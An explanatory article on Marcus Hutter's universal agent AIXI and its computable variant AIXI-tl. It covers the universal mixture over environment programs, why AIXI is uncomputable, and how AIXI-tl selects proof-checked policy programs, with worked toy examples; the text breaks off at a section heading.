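# AIXI-tl and where its candidate programs come from

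## What are AIXI and AIXI-tl?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act in an environment about which it initially has no information. The definition treats every computer program as a possible description of the environment and gives short programs more weight than long ones. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under this weighting. No computer can carry out this calculation. AIXI-tl is a computable variant that limits the length of the programs it handles to $l$ and the time each of them may run before every action to $t$.

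The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced both agents in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). There he wrote their names as AIξ and AIξ<sup>tl</sup>, using the Greek letter xi, his symbol for the weighted collection of programs. Interest in AIXI is mostly theoretical. The abstract of the current textbook, Google DeepMind's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an upper bound on what any machine intelligence could achieve. Hutter co-wrote both works.

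### The agent and its environment

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides time into cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The action might be the movement of a limb and the observation a camera image. The reward is a number, and it can be 0 in nearly every cycle. In chess, the reward might be 1 at the end of a won game and 0 after each earlier move. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

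The agent's task is to maximise its total reward from the present cycle up to a last cycle $m$, its lifetime. The total matters because good actions often bring reward only later. As Hutter points out, an agent that maximised only the next reward would play chess very badly, even if the environment also rewarded it for capturing pieces.

The agent and the environment can both be programs. Hutter models each as a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a second tape, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) still describes AIXI's environment as a machine that takes in actions and writes out observations and rewards.

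There are two kinds of program. An environment program, $q$, takes the agent's actions and returns percepts, and a policy program, $p$, takes the history and returns the next action. In the chess example, $q$ would contain the rules of the game, the opponent's style of play and the reward for a win, while $p$ would contain a method of choosing moves. The two are the same kind of machine, except that $q$'s output includes the reward. Hutter's practical reason for having the environment supply the reward is that humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to decide what counts as good.

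If the designer knows $q$, the problem is easy in principle. With finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime, there are only finitely many ways to behave, so a computer could try them all against $q$ and keep the best. Hutter remarks that knowledge of the environment has "trivialized everything". He proposed AIXI for the case where $q$ is unknown.

### Weighing every program

To compare all environment programs one needs a common way to run them. Hutter fixes a universal machine $U$, a single Turing machine that can imitate any other when it receives a suitable program. Given an environment program and a list of actions, $U$ prints the percepts with which that environment would respond:

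$$U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1r_1 \dots o_mr_m$$

A program on this machine is a string of bits, and its length $\ell(q)$ is the number of bits. Choosing $U$ is in effect choosing a programming language, and the same environment can take more bits to describe in one language than in another.

AIXI gives each environment program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Ray Solomonoff devised this scheme in the 1960s for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence that the predictor cannot influence. Hutter traces it to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that agrees with the evidence, and to Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest. The scheme gives every program some weight but gives simpler ones more.

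A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$ because that is the probability that $\ell$ flips of a fair coin spell it out. Solomonoff defined the prior probability of a sequence as the probability that $U$ prints something beginning with that sequence when the bits on its program tape are chosen by coin flips.

For these weights to behave like probabilities, their sum must not exceed 1. If every string of bits were a program, the sum would be infinite, because there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, each of weight $2^{-n}$, so every length would contribute 1. The programs must therefore form a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. If 0 is a program, then 00 and 01 cannot be, because the machine would already have read a complete program after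 the first bit. In general, a run of coin flips can begin with at most one program from a prefix-free code. The events "the flips begin with this program" are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities, which are the programs' weights, add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

The universal mixture ξ collects the weights. For any series of actions, it assigns to a series of percepts the combined weight of all the environment programs that would print exactly those percepts in response:

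$$\xi(o_1r_1 \dots o_kr_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_k)\,=\,o_1r_1 \dots o_kr_k} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

ξ is what Hutter calls a semimeasure. It differs from a probability distribution in that the values for all possible next percepts can add up to less than the value of the history before them, because some programs stop printing but keep running. Chance needs no separate treatment, since a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce a noisy environment.

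There is a good argument for predicting with such a mixture. Solomonoff proved that if a computable probability distribution generates a sequence of bits, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and he bounded the total error. As Hutter states the result, the expected squared errors, summed over an infinite future, are at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution, plus a constant. For example, a mixture given the digits of π one after another will soon assign high probability to the correct next digit, with no other information about the sequence. A similar bound holds when the percepts depend on actions, but it covers only the history that the agent's own actions bring about. Hutter is explicit that accurate prediction does not by itself guarantee that the agent will behave as well as one that knew the environment.

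### The action rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent on one line. In cycle $k$ AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_kr_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_mr_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1 \dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where "arg max" stands for the action at which the expression is largest. It is easiest to read from the right.

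The last sum is the universal mixture applied to a complete course of events, from the first action to the last percept. It adds the weights of all environment programs that would produce that course of events. The actions and percepts from cycles before $k$ are already fixed, so any program that would have printed different percepts drops out of the sum. AIXI learns only through this elimination. The surviving programs keep their initial weights, and their share of the total grows as others drop out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the process to an idealised scientist who rules out theories as the data come in.

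The bracket to its left is the reward this course of events would bring from now on. Past rewards do not appear because no action can change them.

The rest of the formula is a chain of alternating maxima and sums. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might produce, weighted by the mixture. Each maximum picks the best action for the agent. They must alternate in time order because the agent chooses each action after seeing the percepts before it. Chess programs that look ahead work in a similar way, except that they use the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

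A toy example shows what the alternation adds. Suppose only two environment programs, of 3 and 4 bits, are consistent with the history, and the agent can go left or right. Going left always gives a reward of 2 under both programs. Going right always gives 0 under the shorter program and 5 under the longer one. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so the shorter one has two thirds of the remaining weight and the longer one has a third.

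With one cycle remaining, the expected reward is 2 for going left and a third of 5, about 1.67, for going right, so the agent goes left. With two cycles remaining, going left twice brings 4, and no other fixed pair of actions does better. But the agent can also go right once and choose its second action based on the reward. A reward of 0 rules out the longer program, and the agent then goes left for a total of 2. A reward of 5 rules out the shorter program, and the agent goes right again for a total of 10. The expected total is two thirds of 2 plus one third of 10, or about 4.67, so AIXI goes right first, even though its formula contains no separate bonus for exploring. Genewein and colleagues note that, in general, AIXI explores when the information is likely to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, and stops once it is certain enough.

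"Go right, then left after a 0 and right after a 5" is a small policy program. This suggests a second way to write the rule, which Hutter shows to be equivalent to the first. Let $R(p,q)$ be the reward that policy program $p$ would collect from environment program $q$ between cycle $k$ and the end. The value of the policy is then

$$V(p) = \sum_{q\ \text{fits the history}} 2^{-\ell(q)} \, R(p,q)$$

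and AIXI acts as the policy with the highest value would act. Dividing by the combined weight of the surviving programs would turn $V$ into an expected reward in the ordinary sense, but it would not change which policy comes out on top. Since the universal mixture supplies the weights, $V$ is the policy's ξ-value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) condenses the definition to a phrase: AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

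This second form includes both environment programs, which are AIXI's hypotheses about the world, and policy programs, which are ways of acting. The formula ranks the policy programs by how well they would do under those hypotheses.

### The time-bounded version

AIXI is uncomputable because the sum runs over infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever print the required percepts. Hutter notes that there is an algorithm whose output eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nothing indicates when it has settled, and it converges far too slowly to be useful.

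Hutter answered this with AIXI-tl in the same report of 2000. He assumes that some program of reasonable length $l$, running for a reasonable time $t$ per cycle, behaves intelligently, and he considers this assumption the basis of the whole field of artificial intelligence. An agent could do at least as well as that program without knowing which one it is, by running every program of at most $l$ bits for $t$ steps in each cycle and acting on the best of their suggestions. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare.

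Ideally, an agent would need no more time than $t$ and still be at least as intelligent as every program within that limit. Hutter doubted that such an agent exists, so he aimed for a weaker result, a computation time of order $t \cdot 2^l$ per cycle, where $2^l$ is an enormous constant for fixed $l$. He thought the hard part was recognising the best suggestion, because the natural measure, the ξ-value, is also uncomputable. His solution relies on mathematical proofs that a program does not overrate its own suggestions.

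AIXI-tl runs policy programs, each of which is a possible way of acting, and chooses among them. Its list of programs is shorter than AIXI's list of hypotheses and also different in kind, since AIXI's hypotheses are possible worlds, which it sums over.

It is not obvious where the list of hypotheses comes from in either AIXI or AIXI-tl. The first question is whether the agent makes its own hypotheses or its definition already includes them all. If the agent does not make them, it is optimal relative to a list that someone else fixed by choosing a machine and a set of bounds. The next question is how much of that optimality would remain under a different choice.

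## Where does AIXI's infinite set of programs come from?

AIXI's definition includes all of its hypotheses from the start, so AIXI does not have to invent them and nobody has to write them down. Once someone has chosen the universal machine $U$, every finite string of bits is a possible input to it, and AIXI's hypotheses are the environments that $U$ simulates when it runs those strings. Hutter explains in a footnote that if $q$ is a binary string, then $q(y)$ means $U(q,y)$, where $y$ stands for the agent's actions. A different universal machine would match the same strings to different environments.

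### The list of all strings

A computer can write out the strings in order of length, and in numerical order within each length:

0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001, ...

You can find a string's place on the list by putting a 1 in front of it, reading the result as a binary number and subtracting 1. For example, 110 becomes 1110, which is binary for 14, so 110 is the 13th string. This matches the strings one-to-one with the whole numbers from 1 upwards, which is what it means for the set to be countably infinite.

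The list never ends, but each string on it has only finitely many others before it. A 20-bit program appears in the first 2,097,150 entries. A 1,000-bit program appears before entry number $2^{1001}$, a finite position that no physical computer will ever reach.

The programs have to form a prefix-free code, so not every string is a complete program. $U$ reads its input bit by bit, and a string counts as a program for a series of percepts if $U$ has read exactly that string by the time it has printed them. Some strings make $U$ run forever without printing anything, and others print percepts that match nothing the agent will ever see. These strings contribute no weight, because their output never matches the history. Each environment that has a program has infinitely many, because a programmer can always add instructions that do nothing, and all of these programs contribute weight to that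 environment.

### An example with three programs

Suppose $U$ had only three programs, 0, 10 and 110, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The agent lives for two cycles. In the first, it sees a coloured light whatever it does. In the second, it opens box A or box B and receives the reward inside.

| Program | Weight | Light | Reward in box A | Reward in box B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | red | 1 | 0 |
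| 10 | 1/4 | green | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1/8 | green | 0 | 3 |

If the agent had to choose before seeing the light, it would open box A. The weighted reward for A is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and for B it is 3 × 1/8 = 3/8.

The light turns out to be green. Program 0 would have printed red, so the agent discards it. The other two programs keep their weights of 1/4 and 1/8, which total 3/8, so program 10 has two thirds of the remaining weight and program 110 has one third. The expected reward is 2/3 for box A and a third of 3, or 1, for box B. The agent opens box B, even though the program that puts a reward there is less likely, because AIXI averages over all the surviving programs rather than acting on the most probable one.

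The green light changed the programs' shares of the weight but did not add a program. With only three programs, a blue light would have ruled out all of them, which could leave the agent stuck. That cannot happen with the full list, because for any finite history some program stores the percepts in order and prints them back. Such a program is roughly as long as the record it stores, so its weight is tiny but never zero. If AIXI changes its behaviour after a surprise, as though it had thought of a new theory, a program that was on the list from the beginning has gained a larger share of the weight.

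### The same set as a list of semimeasures

Much of the technical literature describes AIXI's hypotheses differently. For example, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AIXI with a universal mixture of lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. Each semimeasure is a function $\nu$ that, for any series of actions, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every series of percepts.

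Like the universal mixture itself, a semimeasure can give the possible next percepts a total probability of less than 1. For example, an environment might print 0 with probability 1/2, print 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise print nothing more. If the probabilities always sum to 1, the semimeasure is a probability measure. "Chronological" means that a percept can depend on past and present actions but not on future ones.

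A function $\nu$ is lower semicomputable if a program can approach its values from below. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual definition, which requires a computable function $\phi(x,k)$ that never decreases as $k$ grows and has the limit $\nu(x)$. Each $\phi(x,k)$ is therefore a lower bound on $\nu(x)$, but the program need not compute how far the bound is below the true value.

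Writing $e_i$ for the percept $o_ir_i$, the mixture is

$$\xi(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k)$$

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) make the weight $w_\nu$ proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $\nu$'s position on a list of all these semimeasures. An environment that rolls dice is one term in this sum, whereas the sum over programs splits it across many deterministic terms.

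The two descriptions are essentially equivalent. For sequences without actions, *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the output distributions of machines that read coin flips and never erase what they have printed, apart from a technicality about the empty sequence. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) states that feeding coin flips to a universal machine gives a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture comes from some universal machine in this way. For environments that respond to actions, Hutter states that a mixture over semimeasures of limited length and computing time becomes the sum over programs when the limits are removed.

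A computer can therefore list the semimeasures by listing all the machines, just as it listed the strings, and taking the output distribution of each. A machine that gets stuck only loses some probability, which a semimeasure allows. *On Gács' quantum algorithmic entropy* (2014) states as a theorem that there is an effective enumeration of all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

No such list exists for the computable probability measures. A machine gives a probability measure only if, with probability 1, it never gets stuck, and no general test can establish that. Other ways of making the list fail too. Suppose a program could list all the computable measures on sequences of bits, $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$, and how to calculate each one. Then we could build a sequence by choosing as its $n$th bit whichever continuation has the lower probability under $\nu_n$. (If the two are nearly equal, either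 will do.) This sequence is computable, so the measure that gives it probability 1 is too. But $\nu_n$ gives the first $n$ bits of the sequence a probability of about a half at most. The new measure therefore differs from every $\nu_n$, so the list is incomplete.

The same construction fails for semimeasures, because the program has only lower bounds to compare. The bit that looks less likely now may turn out to be more likely.

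The list of semimeasures includes the computable measures, but no program can pick out exactly those entries. *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013) explains that each computable measure appears on the list as an algorithm that approaches it from below. The difficulty is knowing that an entry is a measure, since anyone who knew this could turn the entry into an ordinary computation. The probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1, so lower bounds on the others give an upper bound on the one of interest.

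Including semimeasures also has a mathematical advantage. The mixture of all of them is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it is a mixture of, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* compares this with the fact that there is a universal set among the sets of numbers whose members a program can list, but none among those for which a program can decide membership. Similarly, there is a universal semicomputable semimeasure but no universal computable measure.

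*On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* shows that no semimeasure that a computer can estimate to within any chosen margin of error covers every computable measure. To cover a measure is to always give at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the measure gives. AIXI's beliefs are therefore uncomputable because they are so general, and a cleverer definition that kept this generality would be uncomputable too.

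### Why the list is hard to use

The strings can be listed by counting, but AIXI also has to determine which of them fit the history, which is harder. Suppose the agent has seen a green light, and some program has run for a billion steps without printing anything. It may print green or red at the next step, or it may run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program will eventually stop, a problem known as the halting problem. Deciding whether a program will ever print a given percept is just as hard.

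A computer therefore cannot check the programs one at a time, because if the first string on the list runs forever, the computer never gets to the second. The usual solution is dovetailing, which runs all the programs in interleaved steps. In round $n$, the computer runs each of the first $n$ strings for one more step. The string 110, which is 13th on the list, first runs in round 13 and reaches its hundredth step in round 112, within the first 6,328 steps of the whole computation. The computer eventually runs every step of every program, even if some programs never halt.

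Dovetailing can approximate the universal mixture from below. In the version for sequences that Leike and Hutter describe, the computer keeps a running total and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing the data. The total can only rise, and it approaches the true value.

To choose an action, however, AIXI needs the programs' shares of the weight, or at least a comparison between the actions. A share is the ratio of two running totals, and it can fall as well as rise. In the box example, suppose that program 10 prints green after five steps and program 110 only after a million. Until then, program 10 seems to have all the weight, and box A looks best. When program 110 prints green, the share of program 10 falls to two thirds, and box B becomes the better choice. That choice is final because the example has only three programs. The infinite list always has more programs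 still running, so nothing shows when the best choice has changed for the last time.

A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value. The guesses may be too high or too low, and the program never has to determine how wrong they are. Leike and Hutter show that the mixture's predictions for sequences, the probabilities of the next symbols given the earlier ones, are limit computable but not lower semicomputable. They liken limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which one can interrupt at any time to get a provisional answer.

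### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, measure how uncomputable AIXI is by placing it on the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the imaginary devices, called oracles, that a computer would need to solve them. Computable functions are at the bottom and need no oracle. Limit computable functions come next. A computer could calculate them with a halting oracle, which correctly determines whether any ordinary program stops. Higher levels need oracles that do the same for machines that already have oracles. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything higher, and such an ideal could not guide practical work.

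AIXI is provably not computable, whichever universal machine one chooses. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, an environment program could run it in every cycle to work out what AIXI would do. The environment could give no reward as long as the agent takes those actions, then a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first time the agent does anything else.

Since this environment is a program, it is on AIXI's list and has some fixed weight $w$. AIXI receives no reward in it, and because the mixture learns to predict the results of AIXI's own behaviour, the value AIXI expects from carrying on falls towards zero and eventually drops below $w$. No percept has contradicted the environment, so changing behaviour must have an expected value of at least $w$, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best action is then to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI was already acting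 optimally.

Exact optimality is also difficult because two actions can have exactly the same value. It does not matter which one the agent takes, but the tie is hard to detect. Good enough estimates will eventually show a difference if there is one, but if the values are equal, the estimates only get closer together, and no finite number of them proves that the difference is zero.

Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by accepting an ε-optimal policy, one whose value after every history is within some small number ε of the best possible. The agent then needs only approximate values and can ignore small differences. Their best result is that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon, where the agent has no last cycle and later rewards count for less. They add that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses less and less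 value.

For an infinite horizon, this result depends on a change to the definition of value. Hutter's original definition takes a limit of finite horizons, which counts only the rewards from futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. The second action has the higher value under the original definition. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the first action has the higher value. The revised value is also easier to approximate.

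| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never stops | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | not computable; at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original value | not limit computable for some universal machines | not limit computable for some universal machines |
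| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised value | not computable; at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |

The infinite-horizon result also relies on rewards never being negative, so that extending the horizon cannot lower the total. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the sum of rewards with a more general utility function. It finds that the properties carry over to some utility functions, but that for others the value may not be lower semicomputable.

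Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI's action is "still approximable", by an algorithm whose output eventually settles on the right one. These results seem to contradict him, and the abstract of Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper says that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation". But Hutter's statement holds for the finite lifetime he assumed, as long as no two actions are tied for best. With a finite lifetime, the value of each action is limit computable, so if one action is strictly better than the rest, its estimated value eventually stays above theirs. If two actions are tied for best, their estimates may change places forever, in which case the algorithm never settles, although the agent would lose nothing by taking either action. An ε-optimal agent can be approximated even when there are ties.

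The abstract's claim is also broader than the proofs. The proof that AIXI is not limit computable covers only the infinite horizon with the original definition of value, and only some universal machines. For a finite lifetime, or for the revised definition, Leike and Hutter prove only that AIXI is not computable, so the exact agent might still be limit computable. The answer depends largely on how often ties occur. Leike and Hutter list it as an open question whether some universal mixture produces infinitely many ties for the original infinite-horizon agent.

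Even the ε-optimal agent can be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives a large weight to one environment. This environment behaves like the universal mixture until the agent has observed some number of ones followed by a zero. The number of ones specifies a computation. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the computation stops, but if it does not, the environment eventually stops. Any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must take the second action exactly when the computation stops, so it would have to solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter do not know whether this holds for every universal machine.

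## What does AIXI-tl list, and what happens to the infinity?

Writers usually describe AIXI-tl as AIXI with only short, fast hypotheses. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in an entry for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that it considers only hypotheses of length $l$ that run for less than time $t$, and so needs only an "unphysically large finite computer". *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes it as AIXI with bounds on the running time of the universal machine and the length of the programs. Katayama (2018) gives a more detailed description in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, in which AIXI-tl uses a timeout to deal with environment programs that run forever and a length limit to make the number of programs finite.

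In AIXI-tl the bounds apply to policy programs, not to environment programs as these descriptions say. Hutter's own summaries also apply them to policy programs. For example, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) calls its computable agent superior to "any other time t and space l bounded agent", where "space" means program length. Hutter did define an agent that fits these descriptions, but he rejected it before he arrived at AIXI-tl.

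### The time-limited mixture

The rejected agent follows AIXI's action rule but replaces the universal mixture with a smaller one. The time-limited mixture includes only those semimeasures $\rho$ that have a program of at most $l$ bits and take at most $t$ steps to compute. Writing $e_i$ for the percept in cycle $i$, Hutter defines it as

$$\xi^{tl}(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k) = \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\ t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\, \rho(e_1 \dots e_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k)$$

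The sum has at most $2^l$ terms, and a computer can finish each of them, so the infinity is gone.

The earlier box example shows what the agent loses. After a green light, box A holds a reward of 1 under program 10, and box B holds a reward of 3 under program 110, which has half the weight. AIXI opens box B. Suppose program 110 needs a million steps to print green and $t$ is 1,000. The time-limited mixture excludes program 110, so the agent expects no reward from box B and opens box A.

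This does no harm if the true environment is easy to compute. Hutter thought that many problems are of this kind, including classification, predicting simple sequences and minimising functions that are quick to evaluate. He said the environment may not be easy to compute if it is a strategic game against a strong opponent, because it then includes the opponent's thinking, or if it is a physical system such as the chemistry of biomolecules.

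Hutter's main reason for dropping the time-limited mixture was the way in which the agent plans. AIXI's action rule considers every possible course of events up to the horizon. If there are $|A|$ possible actions and $|E|$ possible percepts, and the agent looks $h$ cycles ahead, its computation time per cycle is of order

$$|A|^h \cdot |E|^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

An agent that already knew the environment and planned by working through every course of events in the same way would need about $|A|^h \cdot |E|^h \cdot t$ steps. The universal agent takes $2^l$ times as long. Hutter was looking for a result of this form, but the informed agent is a weak baseline because it plans by exhaustive search.

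Chess shows how poor AIXI-tl's guarantee is. A brute-force minimax player examines every sequence of moves up to some depth and assumes that its opponent always makes the best reply. With about 30 legal moves for each side, there are 900 ways to play one move each, about 700 million to play three each and about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ to play ten each. In a reasonable time, such a player can look only a few moves ahead. Hutter concludes that the agent is practically useless even if one ignores the factor of $2^l$, since it is guaranteed only to be better than "a very poor player".

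### How AIXI-tl makes its list

Hutter's solution was to list policy programs instead. A policy program can use any method of choosing actions, including the shortcuts of a good chess program. It can also store information on its work tape from one cycle to the next, whereas the brute-force planner starts from scratch every cycle. Hutter thought that probably no AI system of practical interest does that.

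Each policy program prints an action and a claimed value $w$, so that the agent can compare the programs' suggestions. The claimed value is the program's estimate of its own ξ-value, the reward it can expect under the universal mixture. AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest claimed value. Without a check on these values, a program that claimed a million in every cycle would always win, however bad its actions were.

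The check is a mathematical proof. VA(p), which stands for "valid approximation", is the statement that policy program $p$ never claims more than its true ξ-value, in any cycle and after any history. AIXI-tl accepts a program only if it finds a proof of VA(p) within a third bound, the proof length $l_P$. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write out all $2^{l_P}$ strings of $l_P$ bits, and read each one as an encoded proof in a fixed formal system.
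2. Keep the strings that are correct proofs of VA(p) for some program $p$, and put each such $p$ on the list.
3. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
4. In each cycle, give the history to every program on the list and run it for at most $t$ steps. If a program has not printed a claim and an action by then, stop it, set its claim to 0 and assign it an arbitrary action.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
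6. Receive the next percept, add it to the history and go back to step 4.

The first three steps happen only once, before the agent's first action.

A proof in a formal system is a sequence of formulas. Each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of a fixed set of rules, so a computer can check a proof line by line. Nearly all the strings in step 1 are gibberish and fail the check. A string that passes ends with the formula VA(p) for a particular program $p$. This formula contains the text of $p$, so the computer can copy the program from it. A proof shorter than $l_P$ bits also counts, because one can pad it to the full length.

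Suppose the completed list has four programs, $t$ is a million steps, and the agent can go left or right.

| Policy program | Steps it needs | Action | Claim it would print | Claim AIXI-tl uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 200 | left | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| $p_2$ | 800,000 | right | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| $p_3$ | 3,000,000 | left | 0.020 | 0 |
| $p_4$ | 5,000 | left | 0.005 | 0.005 |

AIXI-tl goes right because $p_2$ has the highest claim among the programs that finish in time. Program $p_3$ would have won with another two million steps. Hutter calls this selection rule a "best vote" and contrasts it with a weighted majority, in which the programs' votes add up. If $p_1$ and $p_4$ could combine their claims, left would win by 0.008 to 0.007. AIXI is more like the weighted majority, since it adds up the weighted predictions of all its environment programs before it chooses an action.

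If rewards are never negative, no ξ-value can be below 0, so AIXI-tl can safely assign a claim of 0 to a program that runs out of time. But stopping a program can still make a claim it made earlier too high. The proof of VA(p) concerns the original program, which may run as long as it needs in later cycles. If AIXI-tl stops the program in one of those cycles and substitutes an arbitrary action, the altered program may collect less reward than the original would have.

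### Why programs that disagree with the past stay on the list

AIXI discards an environment program as soon as it prints a percept that differs from the one the agent received. AIXI-tl keeps policy programs even when they would have taken a different action from the one the agent took, and runs them all again in the next cycle.

An environment program that prints the wrong percept describes the world falsely, but a policy program does not predict the agent's actions, so the agent's past actions cannot refute it. A program that plays chess openings badly may be the best one available for the endgame. Discarding it after the first move would prevent AIXI-tl from using it later.

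The list would also shrink quickly. Suppose it starts with $2^{20}$ programs, about a million, and there are two possible actions. If half of the remaining programs disagreed with the agent's choice in each cycle, only one program would be left after 20 cycles.

AIXI does not have this difficulty. Its definition in terms of policies can leave out those that conflict with the past, because each can be replaced by a program that first repeats the agent's actual actions and then behaves like the excluded one. But storing those actions takes space. After 100 cycles with two possible actions, the substitute may need 100 extra bits, which makes it far too long for AIXI-tl's list if $l$ is 20. AIXI-tl therefore has to keep the original program.

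For the same reason, each program has to receive the agent's actual actions as part of its input. Otherwise it would assume that the agent had followed the program's suggestions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the algorithm and accordingly includes hypothetical past actions in the program's output, along with the action it now proposes. A program must be able to continue from a position that other programs created, which Hutter admits is usually very difficult in the middle of a chess game.

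### Where the infinite sum remains

AIXI-tl's list is finite, but the statement that admits a program to the list still refers to infinitely many environment programs. Written out, VA(p) says that for every cycle and every history

$$w \;\le\; V(p) = \sum_{q\ \text{fits the history}} 2^{-\ell(q)} \, R(p,q)$$

The right-hand side is the sum from AIXI's definition, in which $R(p,q)$ is the future reward that $p$ would collect from $q$. Neither $l$ nor $t$ limits $q$, so the sum includes environment programs of every length, however slowly they run.

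AIXI-tl needs only a proof that this sum is at least as large as the claim, so it never calculates the sum itself. Such a proof can be short. For example, the first two terms of the infinite series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... are enough to prove that the total is at least 3/4, because all the other terms are positive.

Suppose that one environment program of 10 bits fits the history, and that $p$ would collect a total reward of 5 from it. The weight of this program is $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024, so it contributes 5/1024 to the sum. If rewards are never negative, every other environment program contributes at least 0. Therefore

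$$V(p) \ge \frac{5}{1024} \approx 0.005$$

and $p$ can safely claim 5/1024. The proof does not need to establish which other programs fit the history or whether they ever print anything.

VA(p) also has to hold for every other history, but a programmer can write $p$ so that one proof covers them all. In each cycle, $p$ runs the 10-bit program on the agent's past actions and compares the output with the percepts the agent received. If they match, $p$ calculates the total reward its own policy would earn from that program up to the last cycle, and claims 1/1024 of it. If they don't match, or $p$ can't complete the calculation, it claims 0. The proof then only has to show that $p$ carries out this procedure correctly. Hutter points out that this is easy to prove, since $p$ does the check itself in every cycle.

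The claim can rise if $p$ examines more environment programs. Suppose a 12-bit program also fits the history and would give $p$ a total reward of 8. It contributes 8/4096, or 2/1024, which raises the safe claim to 7/1024. Suppose also that a rival policy program would collect 6 from the 10-bit program and nothing from the 12-bit one. If both policy programs examine both environments, $p$ claims 7/1024 and the rival 6/1024, so AIXI-tl follows $p$. If $p$ examined only the 10-bit program, it would claim 5/1024 and AIXI-tl would follow the rival. The actions that $p$ recommends and its true ξ-value are the same in both cases, so a policy program has to justify its actions well in addition to choosing them well.

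The argument works only if rewards can't be negative. If a 12-bit environment program could give $p$ a total of −40, it would contribute −40/4096, or about −0.01, more than enough to cancel the 5/1024. Programs not yet examined could always lower the sum, so examining a few terms would no longer give a lower bound. Katayama notes that Hutter assumes non-negative rewards, that only AIXI-tl needs this assumption, and that it is easy to amend. For instance, if there is a lowest possible reward, the designer can add a constant to every reward so that the lowest becomes 0.

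Hutter also did not divide $V$ by the combined weight of the environment programs that fit the history. If he had, a proof about one 10-bit program would no longer guarantee anything, because a computer can approach this combined weight only from below, and the ratio may fall as it finds more programs that fit.

### Slow environments and long ones

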